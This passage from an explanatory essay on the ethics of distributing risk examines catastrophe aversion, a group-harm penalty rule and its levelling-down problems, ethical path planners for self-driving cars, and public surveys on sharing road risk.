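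One half of the proof shows that an equal allocation can always reproduce the unequal plan's death toll. For any pattern of deaths that could occur under the unequal plan, people can draw lots for the places in it. The number of deaths stays the same, but each person's risk becomes a mixture of the original risks, so the risks are more equal. For the other half, Blanchet and colleagues compare the worst cases, in which deaths coincide as much as possible. The more equal allocation's worst case is at least as bad, because more people can die together.

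In one of their examples, three people begin with risks of 10%, 50% and 90%, which gradually become 50% each. The planner wants to keep the average squared number of deaths low, so three deaths count nine times as much as one. If the risks are linked in the best way, the average stays at 2.5 because there are always either one or two deaths. If they are linked in the worst way, it rises from 2.9 to 4.5, because people with equal risks can all live or die together.

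Blanchet and colleagues also consider planners who give some weight to the worst case and the rest to the best. A planner who always favours more equal risks must either consider only the best case or be risk-prone about the number of deaths. One who always favours the smaller range of possibilities must either consider only the worst case or be risk-averse about the number of deaths. The only planner who can do both is one who is indifferent between more and less equal allocations.

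This conflict is stronger than Keeney's because it doesn't assume independence. But it shows only that an equal plan allows more possible outcomes, some of them worse, and not that the worse ones are likely. If a geologist could rule out every building collapsing at once, the range of possible outcomes would be narrower, and a planner with that information might be able to protect people equally with little extra risk of catastrophe.

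### Do people mind catastrophes more?

Keeney's conflict matters only to a planner who is averse to catastrophe, and it isn't clear that the public is. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 survey results on risks to human life. In 13 of them, respondents preferred the option where the number of deaths varied more. In three they preferred the option where it varied less, and the other three results were mixed. In a survey about the London Underground, 67% of respondents thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and 20% thought the single accident was worse.

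Some of this may be a desire for fairness. In another of Keller and Sarin's questions, a health officer has a scarce serum for 100 islanders. Giving everyone an equal dose would leave each with a 10% risk of death. Giving it all to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5% risk and the 50 southerners with a 15% risk. All but one of the 53 people asked chose equal doses. Equal doses make the number of deaths vary slightly more, but that seems unlikely to be why people chose them.

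The answers also depend heavily on wording. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One had a certain result, and the other was a gamble between losing all 600 and losing none. 78% chose the gamble when the results were described as deaths, but 72% chose the certain result when the same results were described as lives saved. Most of the surveys involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they provide little evidence about attitudes to a disaster that could kill millions.

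The sensible attitude probably depends on who is at risk. The US president and vice president don't fly together, because losing both would be much worse than losing one. Thomas Schelling considered a family of four who must fly when one of four planes is defective and nobody knows which. If they each take a different plane, exactly one of them will die. If they all take the same plane, there is a 75% chance that all survive and a 25% chance that all die. Schelling thought they should be encouraged to take the same plane, since nobody would then be left to grieve.

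A planner who wants to treat such cases differently has to consider the total number of deaths in each outcome. Neither rule with φ does this, and both rank Diamond's situation A, where Ann and Bob live or die together, equally with B, where exactly one of them dies. Squaring the number of deaths before averaging gives 2 for A and 1 for B, so it favours B. But the weight of each death then depends on how many other people die. Steuwer rejects this because a death is just as bad for the person who dies, however many others die too.

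Standard cost-benefit analysis avoids that drawback by multiplying the expected number of deaths by a fixed sum of money per life, which makes it neutral about catastrophes. Some European regulators instead limit how often accidents of each size may happen. Suppose they allow an accident with ten or more deaths once in 100 years. A neutral limit would then allow one with 100 or more deaths once in 1,000 years, while a catastrophe-averse limit might allow it only once in 10,000 years. Rheinberger and Treich complain that such limits have little theoretical basis, and the surveys they review suggest that most people wouldn't ask for the stricter limit.

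## Extra penalties when harm falls on one group

The convex function φ gives extra weight to harm concentrated on one person, but it doesn't depend on who the victims are. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. The first policy's victims are effectively drawn at random, while the second's all belong to one identifiable group, such as poor African Americans. The total harm is 1,000 units either way, yet most people would feel quite differently about the second policy.

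Beckers and colleagues therefore ask the modeller to list in advance the groups that a policy must not harm disproportionately. Their rule adds up everyone's expected harm as before, then adds a fixed penalty, α, if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the population average by more than a margin, β. The list can include groups not defined by race or sex, such as the residents of a racially mixed, middle-class neighbourhood where a new freeway might do most of its damage.

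Suppose β is 0.5 and the list contains a poor community of exactly 1,000 people. If they bear all the harm, their average harm is 1 and the population's is 0.01. The gap of 0.99 triggers the penalty, and the policy scores 1,000 + α. If a lottery picks the 1,000 victims from the whole population, everyone's expected harm is 0.01 and there is no gap, so the policy scores 1,000 and ranks as less harmful, as intended.

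Beckers and colleagues call this a brief sketch. They suggest no values for α or β and say that researchers still need to find out how well the approach matches people's judgements. The details matter a lot because the rule as written goes wrong in several ways.

### Closing the gap from the wrong end

The penalty depends on the difference between two averages, so a policymaker can avoid it by making everyone else worse off. Suppose the 1,000 members of the community still suffer one unit of harm each, but each of the other 99,000 people now suffers about 0.495. The population average rises to about 0.5, the gap falls to about 0.5, and the penalty disappears. The community is no better off, and total harm has risen from 1,000 to about 50,000. The original policy scores 1,000 + α, so if α is above about 49,000, the policy that harms everyone ranks as better.

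Philosophers call this levelling down. A smaller α would prevent it here, but Beckers and colleagues suggest a large one so that a policy that singles out no listed group always ranks above any policy that does. To guarantee this, α has to exceed the largest possible difference between two totals. A full unit of harm to each of the 100,000 people then ranks as better than the same harm to the 1,000 alone.

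### One threshold for every group

The penalty is also the same whether a group is just over the margin or far beyond it. If a policy harms 505 members of the community and nobody else, the gap is just under 0.5 and the score is 505. Harming one more member adds 1 + α. Each further victim in the community adds only 1, so the rule gives no extra reason to stop at 506 rather than 1,000. Pushing a second listed community over the margin adds no further penalty, because the rule adds α only once.

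Large groups may never exceed the margin. If women make up half of the population, a policy that does a full unit of harm to every woman and none to any man produces a gap of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which doesn't exceed β, so there is no penalty. With a lower β, the penalty would apply to this case, but also to much smaller differences between small groups.

The rule uses expected harm, so it also applies no penalty to a lottery between groups. Suppose the population consists of 100 neighbourhoods of 1,000 people each, and officials draw lots to decide which one will bear all the harm from the freeway. Everyone's expected harm is 0.01, so there is no penalty, even though all the harm is certain to fall on one neighbourhood.

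### When every person is a group

Beckers and colleagues suggest that the list could include every set of up to five people, since it may seem unfair for so few to suffer so much. In practice this is the same as listing each person separately, because the average harm in a set of five can't be higher than the harm to its worst-off member.

On such a list, 1,000 known victims scattered across the population trigger the penalty just as the community does, because each bears a harm of 1 and the average is 0.01. Both policies score 1,000 + α, so the rule no longer makes the distinction it was meant to make. Beckers and colleagues accept that when every policy harms some listed group, the choice again depends on the simple sum.

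The result can also depend on how many bystanders the model includes. Take Billy, whose organs could save five patients, and measure everyone's harm from full health. In a model with only these six people, killing Billy gives him a harm of 1 against an average of 1/6, which triggers the penalty. Leaving him alone gives each patient a harm of 1 against an average of 5/6, which doesn't. Any α above 4 therefore protects him. But if the model includes the rest of a town of 100,000, the average is close to zero under both options, so both trigger the penalty. The comparison is then 1 + α against 5 + α, and the hospital should kill Billy. (If the patients' default is their current health of 0.4, their harm stays below the margin and the penalty can protect Billy in either model.)

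### Other rules on the same numbers

The table applies three alternatives to the same population. The sum of squares is the ex ante rule with φ(h) = h². The next column gives the worst-off person's expected harm, for a rule that gives that person priority. The last column applies a cap of 0.1 on anyone's expected harm. The group penalty assumes that only the poor community is on the list.

| Who bears the harm | Simple sum | Group penalty | Sum of squares | Worst-off person | Cap of 0.1 |
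|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people drawn by lottery | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | allowed |
| 1,000 known people, scattered | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | forbidden |
| The poor community | 1,000 | 1,000 + α | 1,000 | 1 | forbidden |
| The community, plus 0.495 for everyone else | 50,000 | 50,000 | about 25,000 | 1 | forbidden |

None of the three alternatives rewards levelling down. The sum of squares rises whenever anyone's harm rises. The last two rows tie if we compare only the worst-off person, and a natural tie-breaker, comparing the next worst-off person and so on, favours the row with less harm. A cap on individual risk is a fixed limit, so a policy that exceeds it can't meet it by harming other people too.

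Strict priority to the worst off and the cap on individual harm both have drawbacks. Strict priority would impose a harm of 0.99 on everyone to spare one person a harm of 1. The cap allows a harm of 0.1 to everyone, which adds up to 10,000, but forbids a policy that causes one person a harm of 0.11 and harms nobody else. The cap also needs a fallback for when every option exceeds it.

All three also treat the community and the scattered victims alike, so they don't solve the problem that Beckers and colleagues started with. One fix is to apply φ to the average harm in each neighbourhood instead of to each person's harm. If ten of the scattered victims live in each of the 100 neighbourhoods, harming them scores 10, harming the poor community still scores 1,000, and levelling down still scores about 25,000. This works neatly only when everyone belongs to exactly one group, and averaging hides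 any concentration of harm within a neighbourhood.

### A self-driving car that mixes the rules

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes software that combines these rules to plan a self-driving car's path. The planner repeatedly generates many possible paths and picks one. The final version of the paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2023.

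For every path, the planner estimates each road user's risk, which is the expected harm from a collision. A model fitted to US crash records rates harm on a scale from 0 to 1. Harm depends mainly on how much the collision would change the person's speed, which in turn depends on the masses of both parties. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist experiences 1,500/1,600, or about 94%, of the combined change in speed. The model has separate versions for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists, and it doesn't use age or sex. Each person's risk from a path is their highest risk at any moment along it.

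The planner then applies a cap, the maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it and staying behind would not, the car stays behind. If no acceptable path exists, the planner ignores comfort and travel time and compares the remaining paths on risk alone. Its risk score has four parts:

- the average risk to all road users
- the average difference in risk between pairs of road users
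- the greatest harm that any possible collision could do, however unlikely it is
- a deduction for risks to people who are themselves responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule.

The second part, which favours equality, allows levelling down again. Suppose one path gives a driver a risk of 0.001 and a cyclist a risk of 0.010, while another gives both of them 0.010. With equal weights, the first two parts add up to 0.0055 + 0.009 = 0.0145 for the first path and 0.010 + 0 = 0.010 for the second. If the paths are otherwise alike, the planner picks the second, which raises the driver's risk tenfold without lowering the cyclist's. For any number of road users, raising the lowest risk slightly reduces the equality part by twice as much as it increases the average. To rule this out, the equality part must therefore have less than half the weight of the average. Such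 choices may be rare on real roads, since a path that endangers the driver will usually give somebody else more room.

Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights when they tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each type of road user, the car's own risks were similar under the ethical and selfish planners, while the risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were clearly lower under the ethical one. But the crashes that happened in the simulation caused about the same harm to other road users as a whole under both planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute partly to the small number of crashes.

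Geisslinger and colleagues left the deduction for responsibility out of their tests because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. They also set no general value for the cap or the weights, which they think society should decide.

### Later planners

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that the 2023 planner estimates every risk from the car's point of view. A car passing through another driver's blind spot may predict both vehicles' paths exactly, while the other driver doesn't know it is there. They also report a criticism that the planner's principles can directly conflict in some situations.

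Their own planner can minimise the car's risk, the risk to others as they would perceive it, or the average of the two. In 683 simulated scenes, switching from the car's own risk to the average raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimising only the risk to others gave the worst overall result because it put the car in so much danger. The average has no term for equality or for protected groups, so the whole improvement comes from counting everyone's risk. As in the earlier tests, the other vehicles didn't react to the car, and Tolksdorf and colleagues had to set by hand how uncertain the other road users were about its movements.

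Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the 2023 planner's risk formula to train a driving program on recorded traffic. The program learns to drive quickly and safely while keeping its accumulated risk score below a limit. Designers choose the limit, and training adjusts the weight on risk, raising it while the score is over the limit and lowering it while the score is under. Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so the program replays them more often. Li and Okhrin report lower risk than the methods they compared it with, without worse driving. However, a limit on accumulated risk doesn't cap each person's risk, so one cyclist could bear most of the total.

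### How people want road risk shared

In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) asked a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany to position a self-driving car between two other road users. Driving closer to one made a collision with that one more likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position gave the lowest overall chance of a crash.

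On average, people gave more room to the car with more passengers, even though this made a crash slightly more likely. The shift was small, about two of the 99 possible positions for each extra passenger. People did much the same when they imagined themselves riding in the self-driving car. This surprised Krügel and Uhl because earlier studies of unavoidable crashes had found that people wanted to ride in cars that protected their passengers at all costs. In a follow-up, 92% of participants knew that the middle was safest for them, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the result.

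A lone cyclist got barely more room than a car with one passenger, and the difference could easily be due to chance. *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) found similar preferences among almost 11,000 people in eight countries. Cyclists did not get extra protection in any of these countries beyond what their greater vulnerability would explain.

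These answers fit adding up expected harm better than they fit a special penalty for harming cyclists. They are only weak evidence against group penalties in general, because each person in the German study judged a single scene, not a year of accident statistics in which one group had borne most of the deaths.

### Comparing a group with its own past

A policy can reduce total deaths and still move risk onto one group. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine self-driving cars that halve road deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also cite a less extreme case from Noah Goodall, in which 1,000 fewer car occupants die but 100 more pedestrians do.

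An expert group advising the European Commission recommended in 2020 that no category of road user should face a greater risk of harm than before, even if total harm falls. This rule compares each group with its own past rather than with the population average, so nobody can satisfy it by harming everyone else. But it would forbid the change in Goodall's example, even though that change saves 900 lives overall. The binding UN and EU regulations are vaguer. They rely on the "absence of unreasonable risk", according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), and that standard doesn't specify how to share the remaining risk.

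The expert group's rule would also be hard to check. Koopman and Widen put the US death rate at about one per 74 million miles driven, so a company needs a very long driving record to show that total deaths have fallen, and a longer one to show it for each category. The rule's effect depends on how regulators choose the categories. If they count all pedestrians together, the danger to children at bus stops could grow unnoticed while pedestrian deaths fall overall. If they use very narrow categories, at least one will nearly always get worse. With one category per person, the rule would forbid any change that raised anyone's risk.
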